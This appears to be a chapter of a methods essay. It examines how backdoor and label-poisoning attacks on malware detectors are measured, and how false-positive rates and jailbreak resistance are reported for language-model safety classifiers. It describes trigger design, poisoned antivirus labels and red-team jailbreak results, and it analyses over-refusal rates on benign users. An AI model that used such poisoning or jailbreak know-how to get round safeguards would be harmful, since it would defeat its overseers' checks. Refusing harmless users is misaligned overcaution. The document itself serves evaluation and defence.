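A trigger may already count as evidence of malware in a clean classifier. Suppose a classifier adds up the scores of a file's features and flags the file if the total is above zero, and a malicious program scores +3 without the trigger. If the trigger scores +2 in the clean model, poisoning has to lower that score to −3 or below, a change of at least 5 points, for the program to go unflagged. If the trigger scores −2, a change of 1 point is enough.

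The poisoned programs also have to outweigh the rest of the training data. If feature values similar to the trigger's are common in malware, many correctly labelled examples will teach the classifier to treat those values as malicious. Reaching an ASR of 90% therefore takes more poisoning, or more effective poisoning, with a suspicious trigger than with one that looks harmless. If the clean model already assigns the trigger −3 or lower, the trigger hides this program without any poisoning.

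Severi and colleagues saw large differences of this kind on EmberNN. When they built triggers from individually chosen feature values, as in the table above, the clean network often flagged almost every benign file that contained them. Triggers copied from combinations of values that already occurred together in benign programs changed the clean network's accuracy on benign files by only about 0.3 points. With 32 features and 6,000 poisoned programs, the ASR was 79.6% for the individually chosen values and 94.9% for the copied combinations.

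This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the methods also differed in other ways. On LightGBM, with 8 features and the same budget, the order was reversed, with the individually chosen values reaching an ASR of 97.2% and the copied combinations 76.3%.

Testing the clean model on malware that carries the trigger would help to separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of the trigger's harmless appearance. Severi and colleagues started from malware that the clean model had recognised, but their description doesn't make clear whether they checked this before or after adding the trigger. If they checked before, some of the ASR could come from the trigger's appearance rather than the backdoor.

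### A backdoor for one malware family

Malware authors have little reason to protect anyone else's malware, so Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) designed a trigger in *Jigsaw Puzzle* meant to work only alongside features shared by one malware family. They expected such a backdoor to be harder to find than one that hides any malware.

Their data consisted of 134,759 benign Android apps and 14,775 malicious ones from 400 families. They used two thirds for training and added about 100 benign apps with the trigger, 0.1% of the training set. The classifier was a small neural network. They measured one ASR on the target family with the trigger and another on all the remaining malware with the same trigger. The attacker wants the first to be high and the second low. These are five of the ten families they tested:

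| Target family | Apps in the family | ASR on the target family | ASR on the remaining malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 48 | 97.9% | 23.4% |
| Tencentprotect | 142 | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| Leadbolt | 210 | 92.7% | 8.7% |
| Cussul | 117 | 91.6% | 66.3% |
| Airpush | 1,021 | 74.2% | 12.3% |

These results also come from editing features directly. With triggers made from code that could be inserted into real apps, the target ASR for Mobisec, Tencentprotect and Leadbolt was between 79% and 93%. Some families are very small. Mobisec, for example, has at most 48 apps to test, so each app changes the ASR in a run by at least 2 percentage points.

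In describing their set-up, Yang and colleagues do not state a threshold or mention resetting one after poisoning. They measured general performance by the F1 score, which combines precision and TPR, and it stayed at about 0.93. The F1 score is a poor guide to the false-positive rate (FPR). With roughly 4,900 malicious and 44,500 benign apps in the test set, their clean model, with an F1 score of 0.926, could have had an FPR of zero and a TPR of 86%, or an FPR of 1.75% and a TPR of 100%.

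### Counting only what the clean model gets right

Yang and colleagues counted an app only if the clean model had classified it correctly, since malware that already gets through doesn't need a backdoor. The set of counted apps therefore depends on the threshold.

Suppose a family has 100 apps. At an FPR of 1%, the clean model catches 90 of them. At 0.1%, it catches only 60. The researchers then add the trigger and test the poisoned model at the same two limits:

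| FPR limit (invented figures) | Caught by the clean model | Of those, missed by the poisoned model | ASR under the rule | Share of all 100 apps missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 72 | 80% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 85% |

At the stricter limit, more of the family gets through, yet the ASR falls. The 30 apps that drop out of the count were borderline cases that the trigger hid easily, and the 60 that remain are harder to hide. So under this rule, a stricter limit can raise or lower the ASR, even though a higher threshold can only help malware pass. The same is true of Severi and colleagues' figures. Yang and colleagues' results table does not show how many apps the rule removed from each family, so readers cannot convert its ASRs into the share of the family that gets through.

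The rule also affects false alarms. Yang and colleagues report an FPR of at most 0.09% on benign apps carrying the trigger, but they counted only apps that the clean model had passed. The figure therefore includes only new false alarms, and the total FPR may still exceed the 0.1% limit. If the clean model had an FPR of 1% and the poisoned model repeated all of those false alarms, the actual rate on benign apps carrying the trigger could be almost 1.1%.

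### Why the two success rates belong together

A high target ASR alone does not show that a backdoor is selective. Yang and colleagues also built an ordinary backdoor that hid any malware carrying its trigger, with an ASR of 99.98%. It would probably beat every attack in their table if the only measure were success on a chosen family. A low ASR on the remaining malware is not enough evidence either, because a trigger that did nothing would also achieve it.

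Airpush shows the trade-off. The two rates were 74.2% and 12.3% with the default settings, and rose to 90.8% and 42.3% when Yang and colleagues changed the settings to favour the target family. The attack then protected more of the family but was much less selective, so reporting only the first rate would make the change look like a pure improvement. Cussul and Tencentprotect have high second rates for a different reason. Their apps resemble other malware, so the trigger has little to distinguish them by.

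The second rate covers many more apps than the first. For Mobisec, 23.4% of the remaining malware in the test set is about 1,000 apps, compared with at most 48 in the family. The second rate measures how specific the trigger is, much as the wrong-passcode tests did for deepfake detectors. It doesn't mean that the detector would miss 1,000 more malicious apps in ordinary use, because other authors' malware would not carry the trigger.

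Selectivity was meant to make the backdoor harder to detect, and MNTD, a scanner that tries to tell backdoored models from clean ones, did perform worse on selective backdoors. Its AUC was 0.96 for the ordinary backdoor and between 0.52 and 0.55 for three selective ones. But selectivity may not be the main reason for the difference. The backdoor for Cussul also escaped detection, even though it worked on two thirds of other malware, and the ordinary backdoor used a different kind of trigger.

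### What a test at 0.1% would need

Neither study would need a new attack to report results at 0.1% FPR. If the trained models still exist, researchers could score the test files again. Otherwise they would have to retrain the models first, and Yang and colleagues offer access to their code on request. For each study, the new measurements would be:

1. Thresholds recalibrated on clean benign files, for the clean model and for every poisoned one.
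2. The actual FPR on other benign files, and the TPR on malware without the trigger.
3. A new count of the malware that the clean model catches at its stricter threshold, both with and without the trigger.
4. The ASR on that malware, along with the share of all trigger-bearing malware that gets through. For Jigsaw Puzzle, this means both figures for the target family and both for the remaining malware.
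5. The FPR on all benign files with the trigger, including those that the clean model already flagged.

EMBER has enough benign files for a rough answer. Using half of its 100,000 benign test files to set the threshold would leave 50 files above it, for a relative error of about 28%, and the other half could be used to check the result. Using half of Yang and colleagues' benign test apps would leave only 22 above the threshold, for an error of about 43%. They sampled only a tenth of the apps in the AndroZoo archive, so they could reduce that error by collecting more.

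## Poisoned antivirus labels: one attack measured at 0.1% and 1%

*Trust Under Siege*, by Tianwei Lan and colleagues, reports the success of one attack on Android malware detectors at false-positive rates (FPRs) of 0.1% and 1%. Against one detector, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0% at an FPR of 0.1% and 100% at an FPR of 1%.

### One app and ten runs

Developers of malware detectors often take their training labels from antivirus engines. The AndroVenom attack causes those engines to label harmless copies of a legitimate app as malware, so a detector trained on the labels flags the real app.

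Kaspersky Lab (2015) said it was one of several antivirus companies affected by a similar incident in 2012, when an unknown source caused false alarms by uploading bad files to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus engines.

Lan and colleagues used 160 apps to check that real antivirus engines would apply the wrong labels. They simulated everything after that step to avoid contaminating public data. In measuring ASR, they therefore assumed that every poisoned app reaches the training set with a malware label.

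They collected 20,769 benign apps from Google Play and 20,329 malicious ones from 196 families. Ten times, they trained on a random 80% of the apps and tested on the other 20%, which included about 4,150 benign apps. Three detectors (a linear support vector machine, boosted decision trees and a neural network) used Drebin features, such as the permissions an app requests. Two others, both random forests, used MaMaDroid and MalScan features, which describe how an app's functions call one another.

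They computed thresholds separately for each classifier to give FPRs of 0.1% and 1%. They don't describe a separate calibration set, so they may have computed the thresholds from the test apps.

The target was TikTok. Lan and colleagues added between 5 and 1,000 variants of it to the training data, labelled as malware, and checked whether the detector then flagged the unaltered app. The ASR is the share of the ten runs in which it did, so it can only be a multiple of 10%. These are the results for the Drebin detectors, with the true-positive rate (TPR) of the clean model for comparison:

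| Detector | FPR | Clean TPR | ASR, 5 variants | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 1% | 92.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear model | 0.1% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Boosted trees | 1% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Boosted trees | 0.1% | 88.2% | 0% | 30% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
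| Neural network | 1% | 90.4% | 80% | 70% | 90% | 70% | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| Neural network | 0.1% | 51.9% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 40% |

At 1% FPR, five variants, or 0.015% of the training set, made the linear model flag TikTok every time. At 0.1% FPR, even 1,000 variants never did. But the linear model is not a safe choice at that threshold, because it misses 43% of malware.

The ranking of the detectors by vulnerability also depends on the threshold. With five variants, the neural network was the hardest of the three to attack at 1% FPR and the easiest at 0.1%. With 1,000 variants, the linear model always flagged TikTok at 1% and never at 0.1%, while the boosted trees flagged it every time at both limits. A claim that one kind of model is more vulnerable than another therefore needs to specify the FPR and the poisoning budget.

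At 1% FPR, five variants produced an ASR of 100% against the boosted trees. Lan and colleagues still call the boosted trees the most robust of the three, because their TPR at 1% FPR hardly changed as the number of variants grew. The stable TPR shows only that the attack left the detector's general performance intact.

They suggest that boosted trees learn the attacker's task better because they can fit more complex boundaries. The way the models train may also matter. In a linear support vector machine, raising a training item's score doesn't reduce the error further once the item is on the right side of the boundary by a set margin. If a few variants bring TikTok's score up to that margin and the threshold for 0.1% FPR is higher still, adding another 995 near-copies would change little. Boosted trees usually train with a measure of error that keeps falling as such an item's score rises,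 which would fit their steady climb from 0% to 100%. TikTok's scores would be needed to test this explanation.

### When the attacker wants a false alarm

TikTok is harmless, so the attack succeeds when the detector flags it. A limit on the average FPR allows some false alarms, whichever apps they fall on. Among 4,150 benign test apps, a detector can flag up to 4 at a limit of 0.1% and up to 41 at 1%. It can meet either limit while flagging TikTok in every run.

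Recalibrating the threshold would just push some other benign app below it. The FPR also weights every app equally, so a false alarm on TikTok raises it no more than one on an app with a hundred users.

A stricter limit makes this kind of attack harder. If a trained model flags TikTok at 0.1% FPR, it also flags it at 1%, but the reverse isn't always true. The two ASRs therefore show roughly where TikTok's score fell. In every run with poison, the linear model scored it among the top 1% of benign apps but not the top 0.1%. With five variants, the neural network scored it in the top 0.1% in six runs, in the top 1% but not the top 0.1% in two, and below the top 1% in the remaining two.

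Researchers could report this position directly, as the share of benign apps that score at least as high as the target. That share is roughly the lowest FPR at which the attack works. Listing it for each run would require no extra training and would let readers work out the ASR at other FPR limits.

It would also make the baseline more informative. The clean models never flagged TikTok at either limit, so poisoning probably accounts for nearly all the successes. But the clean results show only that TikTok was outside the top 1% of benign scores. A clean detector might already have scored it above 98% of benign apps, perhaps because a large app uses many of the same permissions and functions as malware. In that case, the poison only had to move it slightly higher in the ranking.

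### How much ten runs can show

With only ten runs, an ASR of 60% is a rough estimate. The table gives 95% intervals for several results, calculated in three ways:

| Runs in which the attack worked | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% |
| 2 of 10 | −5% to 45% | 6% to 51% | 3% to 56% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% |
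| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 69% to 100% |

Error bars usually come from the normal approximation, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors. It fails badly here. For two successes, the interval extends below zero, and for none or ten it has zero width, which implies complete certainty about the success rate.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated benchmarks with 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage, but they consider it wider than necessary. For an ASR of 60%, the choice makes little difference, since the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals both include rates below one third and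 above four fifths.

Some contrasts in AndroVenom's results are still clear. At every budget, the linear model's results at 0.1% and 1% FPR differ by ten successes to none, which would be extremely unlikely if the true ASR were the same at both thresholds.

Lan and colleagues suggest that the neural network's ASR fluctuates because different variants shift its complex decision boundaries in different ways. Over the seven budgets at 0.1% FPR, the attack worked in 30 of 70 runs, or 43%. If the true ASR were 43% at every budget, the ASR measured in groups of ten independent runs would have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. The observed standard deviation is 15 points. Chance alone could therefore explain the fluctuation, although the budget could also have a modest effect.

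Lan and colleagues also write that with 10 and 50 variants, the boosted trees' ASR at 0.1% FPR was significantly higher than the other two models'. But with 10 variants, the neural network's ASR was higher, at 40% against the boosted trees' 30%. With 50, the boosted trees had the higher ASR, at 50% against 20%, but a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about a third of the time.

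Using a new split for every run was sensible. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that the division into training and test data causes much more variation than a neural network's random starting weights, and recommends several random splits. Retraining on one fixed split can add very little information. In a simulation in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), 20 training runs on a fixed split improved the estimate of a small neural network's error about as much as doubling the test set would have. For ridge regression, a linear method, 20 runs gave no better an estimate than one.

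New splits of one dataset are still not fully independent, because any two of AndroVenom's training sets share about 80% of their apps. If K results all have the same correlation ρ with one another, they carry as much information as

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent results. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.1, that is only about five. The intervals in the table may therefore be too narrow, and they would not cover differences between this dataset and another collection of apps in any case.

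### Why one app is not enough

More runs would narrow the interval for TikTok. With 60 successes in 100 independent runs, it would be about 50% to 70%. But more runs on TikTok would not show how well the attack works on other apps.

ASR can differ widely between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make an image classifier assign each of 100 pictures of planes to nine wrong classes in turn. They trained eight models for each of the 900 combinations of picture and wrong class. The average ASR was 78.94%, but few combinations were close to it. The attack worked in all eight trials for 58.67% of combinations and in fewer than 40% of trials for 17.44%. A test of only one picture and one wrong class would therefore most likely have given an ASR of 100%.

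Xu and colleagues could partly predict which images would resist the attack by measuring how consistently clean models classified each image correctly during training. For planes, the average ASR was 47% for the most consistently classified images and 94% for the least. They recommend reporting the ASR on the hardest targets instead of averaging over random ones. Their prediction method did not work consistently on a second image dataset, and their attack left the training labels correct, so their figures can't be applied to Android apps, but they are still a good reason not to treat TikTok as typical.

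If an attacker cares about only one app, a result for that app is useful on its own. A developer choosing a detector needs results for a range of targets, including apps that a clean model scores well below the threshold. Testing 20 apps separately, with ten runs each, would take 200 training runs for every detector and poisoning budget. Targeting all 20 at once would take fewer runs but more poison in total, which could do more general damage.

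### Damage to the whole detector

Lan and colleagues also tested an availability attack, in which they relabelled randomly chosen benign training apps as malware. With no chosen target, there is no ASR to report. Instead, they give the TPR at a fixed FPR and, for some detectors, the FPR at a fixed TPR of 95%. Each cell below compares the clean model with one trained after the largest attack:

| Detector | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | FPR at 95% TPR |
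|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 60.1% → 23.4% | 92.4% → 57.3% | 1.7% → 12.0% |
| Boosted trees | 85.2% → 71.8% | 96.5% → 91.3% | 0.6% → 3.0% |
| Neural network | 54.9% → 7.9% | 90.3% → 46.7% | 2.1% → 13.9% |

In this attack, they relabel 6,575 benign training apps. That is 20% of the whole training set and about 40% of its benign apps, although they describe it as 20% of the benign apps.

An operator who can investigate only a fixed number of false alarms needs the TPR at a fixed FPR, which shows how much malware gets through after the attack. An operator who insists on catching 95% of malware needs the FPR at that TPR, which comes from the same curve. For the linear model, keeping the TPR at 95% after the attack would raise the number of false alarms on 4,150 benign apps from about 70 to about 500.

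The targeted attack can do far less general damage than the availability attack with a similar amount of poison. Adding 1,000 TikTok variants, about 3% of the training set, barely changed the neural network's TPR at 1% FPR, which was 90.7% with them and 90.4% without. In the availability attack, relabelling 2% of the training set reduced this TPR to 85.7%, and relabelling 5% reduced it to 77.7%. The damage depends on how widely the wrong labels are spread, as well as how many there are.

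At 0.1% FPR, it is harder to tell whether the targeted attack did any general damage. The neural network's average TPR ranged from 44.4% to 59.6% across the budgets, and its standard deviation between runs reached 16 points. Even the clean network averaged 51.9% in the targeted experiment and 54.9% in the availability experiment. A real loss of several points could easily go unnoticed. The threshold is probably one source of this noise, since it may rest on only the four or five highest of about 4,000 benign scores.

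The smaller version of the availability experiment has a worse problem. It used 1,000 apps in total, which left 100 benign ones for testing, far too few for an FPR limit of 0.1%. The reported TPR at 0.1% FPR is therefore the TPR with no false alarms on those 100 apps.

In that experiment, Lan and colleagues relabelled eight of the 800 training apps (1%), and the neural network's TPR at the supposed 0.1% FPR limit fell by 20.4 points, from 66.8% to 46.4%. But the standard deviations between runs were 25 and 28 points, so the drop was only about 1.7 standard errors if the runs were independent. In the large experiment, relabelling 1% of the training set lowered the TPR at 1% FPR by between 0.5 and 2 points. It is therefore misleading to describe 1% poisoning as denial of service without naming the detector and the FPR limit.

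### A filter that also removed detection

Lan and colleagues tried to defend the detectors with Deep KNN, a filter that compares the label of each training app with the labels of the most similar apps and discards those that don't fit. They tested it with 100 TikTok variants in the training data. These are the results when the filter looked at 11 neighbours:

| Detector | ASR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | ASR at 1% FPR |
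|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, MalScan | 100% → 0% | 62.6% → 12.7% | 100% → 100% |
| Random forest, MaMaDroid | 100% → 0% | 55.5% → 9.2% | 100% → 100% |
| Boosted trees | 80% → 0% | 86.8% → 69.3% | 100% → 100% |
| Linear model | 0% → 0% | 61.7% → 64.1% | 100% → 90% |
| Neural network | 30% → 80% | 54.1% → 57.9% | 70% → 100% |

With the filter, the ASR at 0.1% FPR was 0% for both random forests and the boosted trees. But the forests also missed about nine in ten malicious apps (a TPR of about 10%). Their failure to flag TikTok is therefore weak evidence that the filter worked, since a detector that flagged nothing would also have an ASR of 0%.

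Even without an attack, the filter lowered the clean MalScan detector's TPR at 0.1% FPR from 66.8% to 14.3%. At 1% FPR, the poisoned MalScan detector still caught 77.3% of malware after filtering, but it also flagged TikTok in all ten runs. The filter had moved TikTok out of the top 0.1% of benign scores but not out of the top 1%.

The case is less clear for the boosted trees, which still caught 69.3% of malware at 0.1% FPR after filtering. An operator worried about this attack might accept the loss of 17.5 points, but would get no protection at 1% FPR.

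For the neural network, filtering seemed to make the attack stronger, with the ASR at 0.1% FPR rising from 30% to 80%. But with ten runs in each condition, we can't rule out chance. If the filter had no effect, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 0.07 by Fisher's exact test. Matching the runs by data split would lower this only slightly, to 0.06 in the most favourable case, where five runs change from failure to success and none change back.

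The filter could plausibly raise the ASR. The variants resemble one another and all carry the same wrong label, so their neighbours support that label and the filter keeps them. It may also discard correctly labelled benign apps that resemble TikTok. Lan and colleagues cite the similarity of the variants to explain why the filter gives so little protection. More runs could establish whether it actually raises the ASR.

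### Bi-Iocane's missing threshold

In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a related attack, Bi-Iocane, on eight Windows malware detectors. It also works through wrong antivirus labels, but in both directions. They chose 30 malicious programs for the attacker to pass off as benign and 30 benign programs for the attacker to get flagged as malicious. The clean detectors classified all 60 correctly.

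The average ASR was 92.08% with labels from 13 antivirus engines and the largest poisoning budget, which was 0.06% of the training set per target. The researchers poisoned the data for all 60 targets together, so the total budget was 3.7% of the training set.

They say they trained each detector with the recommended configuration from its original implementation, but they do not state a decision threshold or an FPR for any of them. They measure stealth by F1 score, which averaged 97.43% for the clean models and 97.37% for the models poisoned with all 60 targets.

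As with Jigsaw Puzzle, the F1 score does not determine the FPR. The test data had almost equal numbers of benign and malicious programs, in which case

F1 = 2 × TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR).

A detector with an F1 score of 97.43% could have an FPR of zero and a TPR of 95%, or an FPR of 5.3% and a TPR of 100%. The weakest of the eight detectors had a clean F1 score of 93.48%, so its FPR could be as high as 14%. Yang, Wang and colleagues also measured precision and TPR separately, from which the FPR could be calculated.

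The F1 score of 97.37% is also an average over five poisoning budgets, whereas the ASR of 92.08% is for the largest, so the average could hide a bigger drop in F1 at that budget. An F1 score at one threshold also doesn't show how much performance fell at stricter ones. In AndroVenom's availability experiment, relabelling 5% of the training set reduced the boosted trees' TPR by 1.4 points at 1% FPR but by 7.1 points at 0.1% FPR.

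Bi-Iocane's 92.08% can't be meaningfully ranked against AndroVenom's results, because AndroVenom's ASR on the linear model is either 100% or 0%, depending on the threshold. Bi-Iocane's figure also averages two goals that respond to the threshold in opposite ways: its ASR was 96.66% for malware passing as benign and 87.50% for benign programs flagged as malware. For the same trained models and targets, a higher threshold could only raise the first figure and lower the second, so the average might move either way. Only the 87.50% measures the same kind of error as AndroVenom's ASR, and the FPR for that Bi-Iocane result is unknown.

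AndroVenom's ASR comes from one target and ten training runs, while Bi-Iocane's comes from 60 targets, with one figure for each detector and budget and no measure of variation between repeated runs. Sixty targets better show how the attack works across programs, but they share a trained model, so an unusual training run can affect many of them at once.

The results for MalConv2, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, suggest that this may have happened. When Yang, Wang and colleagues doubled the budget from 0.015% to 0.03% per target, successes fell from 58 of 60 to 42, then rose to 52 when they doubled it again. More poison may sometimes interfere with itself, but variation between training runs seems at least as likely an explanation. An interval that treated the 60 targets as independent would not account for that variation.

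They also tested six defences against Bi-Iocane, and the average ASR stayed between about 83% and 87% with labels from the 13 engines. The largest effect on a single detector came from filtering out training items with suspicious loss values, which lowered the ASR from 100% to 55% on IMCFN, a detector that turns programs into images before classifying them. The defence results include only the ASR, so the filter could be a useful defence, or this could be another case like the random forests, where the filter also stopped the detector from finding most malware.

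## Safety classifiers for language models

Companies that run chatbots use classifiers to check what users ask and what the model answers. Developers usually publish a false-alarm rate for these classifiers, whereas the Bi-Iocane study reported none for its malware detectors. The rate matters commercially because each false alarm can mean refusing a user who asked a harmless question.

Safety classifiers differ in what they detect. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents Anthropic's system, which flags requests and answers that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Its main purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that get a model to answer most harmful questions in a field. Meta's documentation for its freely available classifier, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, defines a prompt as malicious if it explicitly tries to override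 the model's instructions, even if the request is harmless or the attempt would fail. A plainly worded question about making nerve gas would therefore count as harmful for Anthropic's classifier and benign for Meta's, so their false-positive rates (FPRs) are not comparable.

### Recall at a 1% false-positive rate

Meta reports recall, another name for the true-positive rate (TPR), at an FPR of 1%. It compares two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 with the previous version:

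| Classifier | AUC, English | TPR at 1% FPR, English | Attacks prevented at a 3% loss of utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 67.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, large | 0.998 | 97.5% | 81.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, small | 0.995 | 88.7% | 78.4% |

The old version's AUC is only 0.011 below its large successor's, but it missed almost four fifths of the attacks at 1% FPR. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) warns of the same problem in security classifiers with poorly calibrated scores. Meta credits the successor's improvement to a new training objective that makes prompts resembling known attacks reliably score highest.

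The last column comes from AgentDojo, a test environment for AI agents, and caps the agent's loss of usefulness instead of the FPR. The old version looks much closer to the new ones on this measure. Because the data differ too, the table can't show whether the data or the cap narrowed the gap. Meta also does not give the number of benign prompts in its private benchmark, which readers would need to judge how precise the 1% FPR is.

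### Refusal rates on real traffic

Sharma and colleagues tested their first classifiers by paying people to break them. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000 or more hours of trying, but the system refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well a system with few enough refusals to be usable would resist jailbreaks.

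A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals. Anthropic said this increase was not statistically significant. But if both systems received the same conversations and the classifiers could only add refusals, the classifiers caused all 19, and the true increase is probably between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

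Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four systems, including their own version of the 2025 design. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a human tester found an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight harmful questions:

| System | Live queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, separate checks on questions and answers | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
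| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Production system | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The single classifier refused fewer users than the 2025 design, and testers broke it less often, so a difference in thresholds does not explain its advantage. Chance might explain it, because testers found only 15 vulnerabilities in the two systems together. If the systems were equally strong, a split at least this favourable to the single classifier would occur about a quarter of the time.

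Anthropic's production system screens all traffic with a probe, a classifier that reads the language model's internal activity and needs very little computing power. According to Anthropic, the probe passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, but the whole system refused only 0.05%. A false alarm by the probe alone uses some computing time, but the user never sees it, so the relevant FPR is that of the whole system. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google has also added probes to its Gemini models.

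A refusal rate on live traffic also overstates the FPR, since some of the refused queries are harmful. Suppose one query in 10,000 is harmful and the system catches 90% of those. They would account for 0.009 percentage points of the 0.05% refusal rate, and the FPR would be about 0.041%.

Newer announcements are harder to interpret. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model's safeguards were deliberately cautious and triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Flagged queries went to a weaker model instead of being refused, which makes false alarms less disruptive and a higher rate of them easier to accept. Even so, the founder of one company told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

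Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported about 85% fewer switches to the weaker model on biology questions. The following month, Axios reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Neither percentage gives the rate that remained. Interventions per session also differs from the share of sessions with an intervention. If a few users each trigger ten interventions in a session, cutting those to four reduces their total by 60%, but every one of those sessions still has an intervention.

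### Messages, conversations and streamed answers

If a classifier flags a benign message with probability p, and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a conversation of n messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| FPR per message | 5 messages | 20 messages | 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.025% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |

A threshold that gives an FPR of 0.1% per message gives an FPR of about 2% per 20-message conversation. To keep the rate per conversation at 0.1%, the developer would need a higher threshold, with an FPR of 0.005% per message.

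In practice, false alarms cluster because messages in the same conversation tend to share a topic, as when a chemistry student asks only about chemistry. If the classifier flagged either every message in a conversation or none of them, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per message would also be 0.1% per conversation. Real conversations fall between this case and the one where false alarms are independent, so developers have to measure the per-conversation rate on whole conversations.

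Cunningham and colleagues describe their production system's refusal rate of 0.05% as substantially lower than the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the first is per query and the second is per conversation. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 0.05% per query would reach 0.38% in a conversation of about eight queries. The two systems also covered different weapons and used different thresholds. A fairer baseline is Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the 2025 design, which refused 0.073% of live queries. The production system's rate is about a third lower than that.

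Chatbots usually show an answer while the model is still writing it, so Anthropic's classifiers score the answer repeatedly and stop it at the first score above the threshold. The answer's effective score is therefore its highest score at any point. Sharma and colleagues found that answers in a sample of Claude.ai traffic averaged 607 tokens (words or pieces of words). If the classifier checked after every token and each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, it would stop about 45% of harmless answers of that length.

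Successive scores are far from independent, since each check covers nearly the same text as the one before, so the real figure would be much lower. Instead of guessing, a developer can record the highest score in each benign answer and set the threshold using those maxima. The calibration answers need to be about as long as those in live use, because longer answers give the classifier more chances to raise a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues also average scores over neighbouring tokens so that one stray high score does not stop an answer.

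Streaming also affects the count of successful attacks. In a test of about 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, Sharma and colleagues' system blocked 96.7%. They then cut each answer stopped by the output classifier down to the part a user would have seen, and judged 117 of these partial answers harmful. Counting any flag as a successful defence would miss these cases, 1.17% of the attempts.

Prompt Guard 2 processes at most 512 tokens at a time. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a guide for developers, recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning each one. A document of about 10,000 tokens has 20 segments, and at an FPR of 1% per segment, the chance of a false alarm could be as high as 18%. A developer who scans long documents should therefore calibrate the threshold on whole documents, using each one's highest segment score.

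### Live traffic and curated questions

Sharma and colleagues ran the same chemical-weapons classifiers on several kinds of benign data:

| Benign data | Refused because of the classifiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai | 0.38% |
| 1,000 chemistry-related queries from WildChat | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark | 1.50% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions | 26.05% |

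WildChat is a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. On its chemistry-related queries, the language model itself refused 3.6% in addition to those the classifier blocked, so users would have been refused about 7% of the time. The false-positive rate (FPR) on GPQA is almost 70 times the rate on ordinary traffic. A threshold set for a 1% FPR on GPQA questions would have to be much higher, which would let more attacks through to prevent false alarms that few users would have seen. Calibrating on live traffic gives the right average rate for the product's users, but a graduate chemist can still be refused on one question in four.

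*Gandalf the Red* (2025) found much higher false-positive rates on borderline prompts written to be difficult than on ordinary prompts. On the ordinary prompts, one model's rate ranged from 0% to 2.4%, depending on the defence.

Sharma and colleagues allowed their classifiers to add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on longer WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. They also limited the FPR on single WildChat messages to 5%. Many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers could meet all these limits, so the researchers chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks in their own test set. With two classifiers, the system's FPR alone does not identify its operating point. Choosing the pair by its results on known attacks may also make the reported TPR slightly too high.

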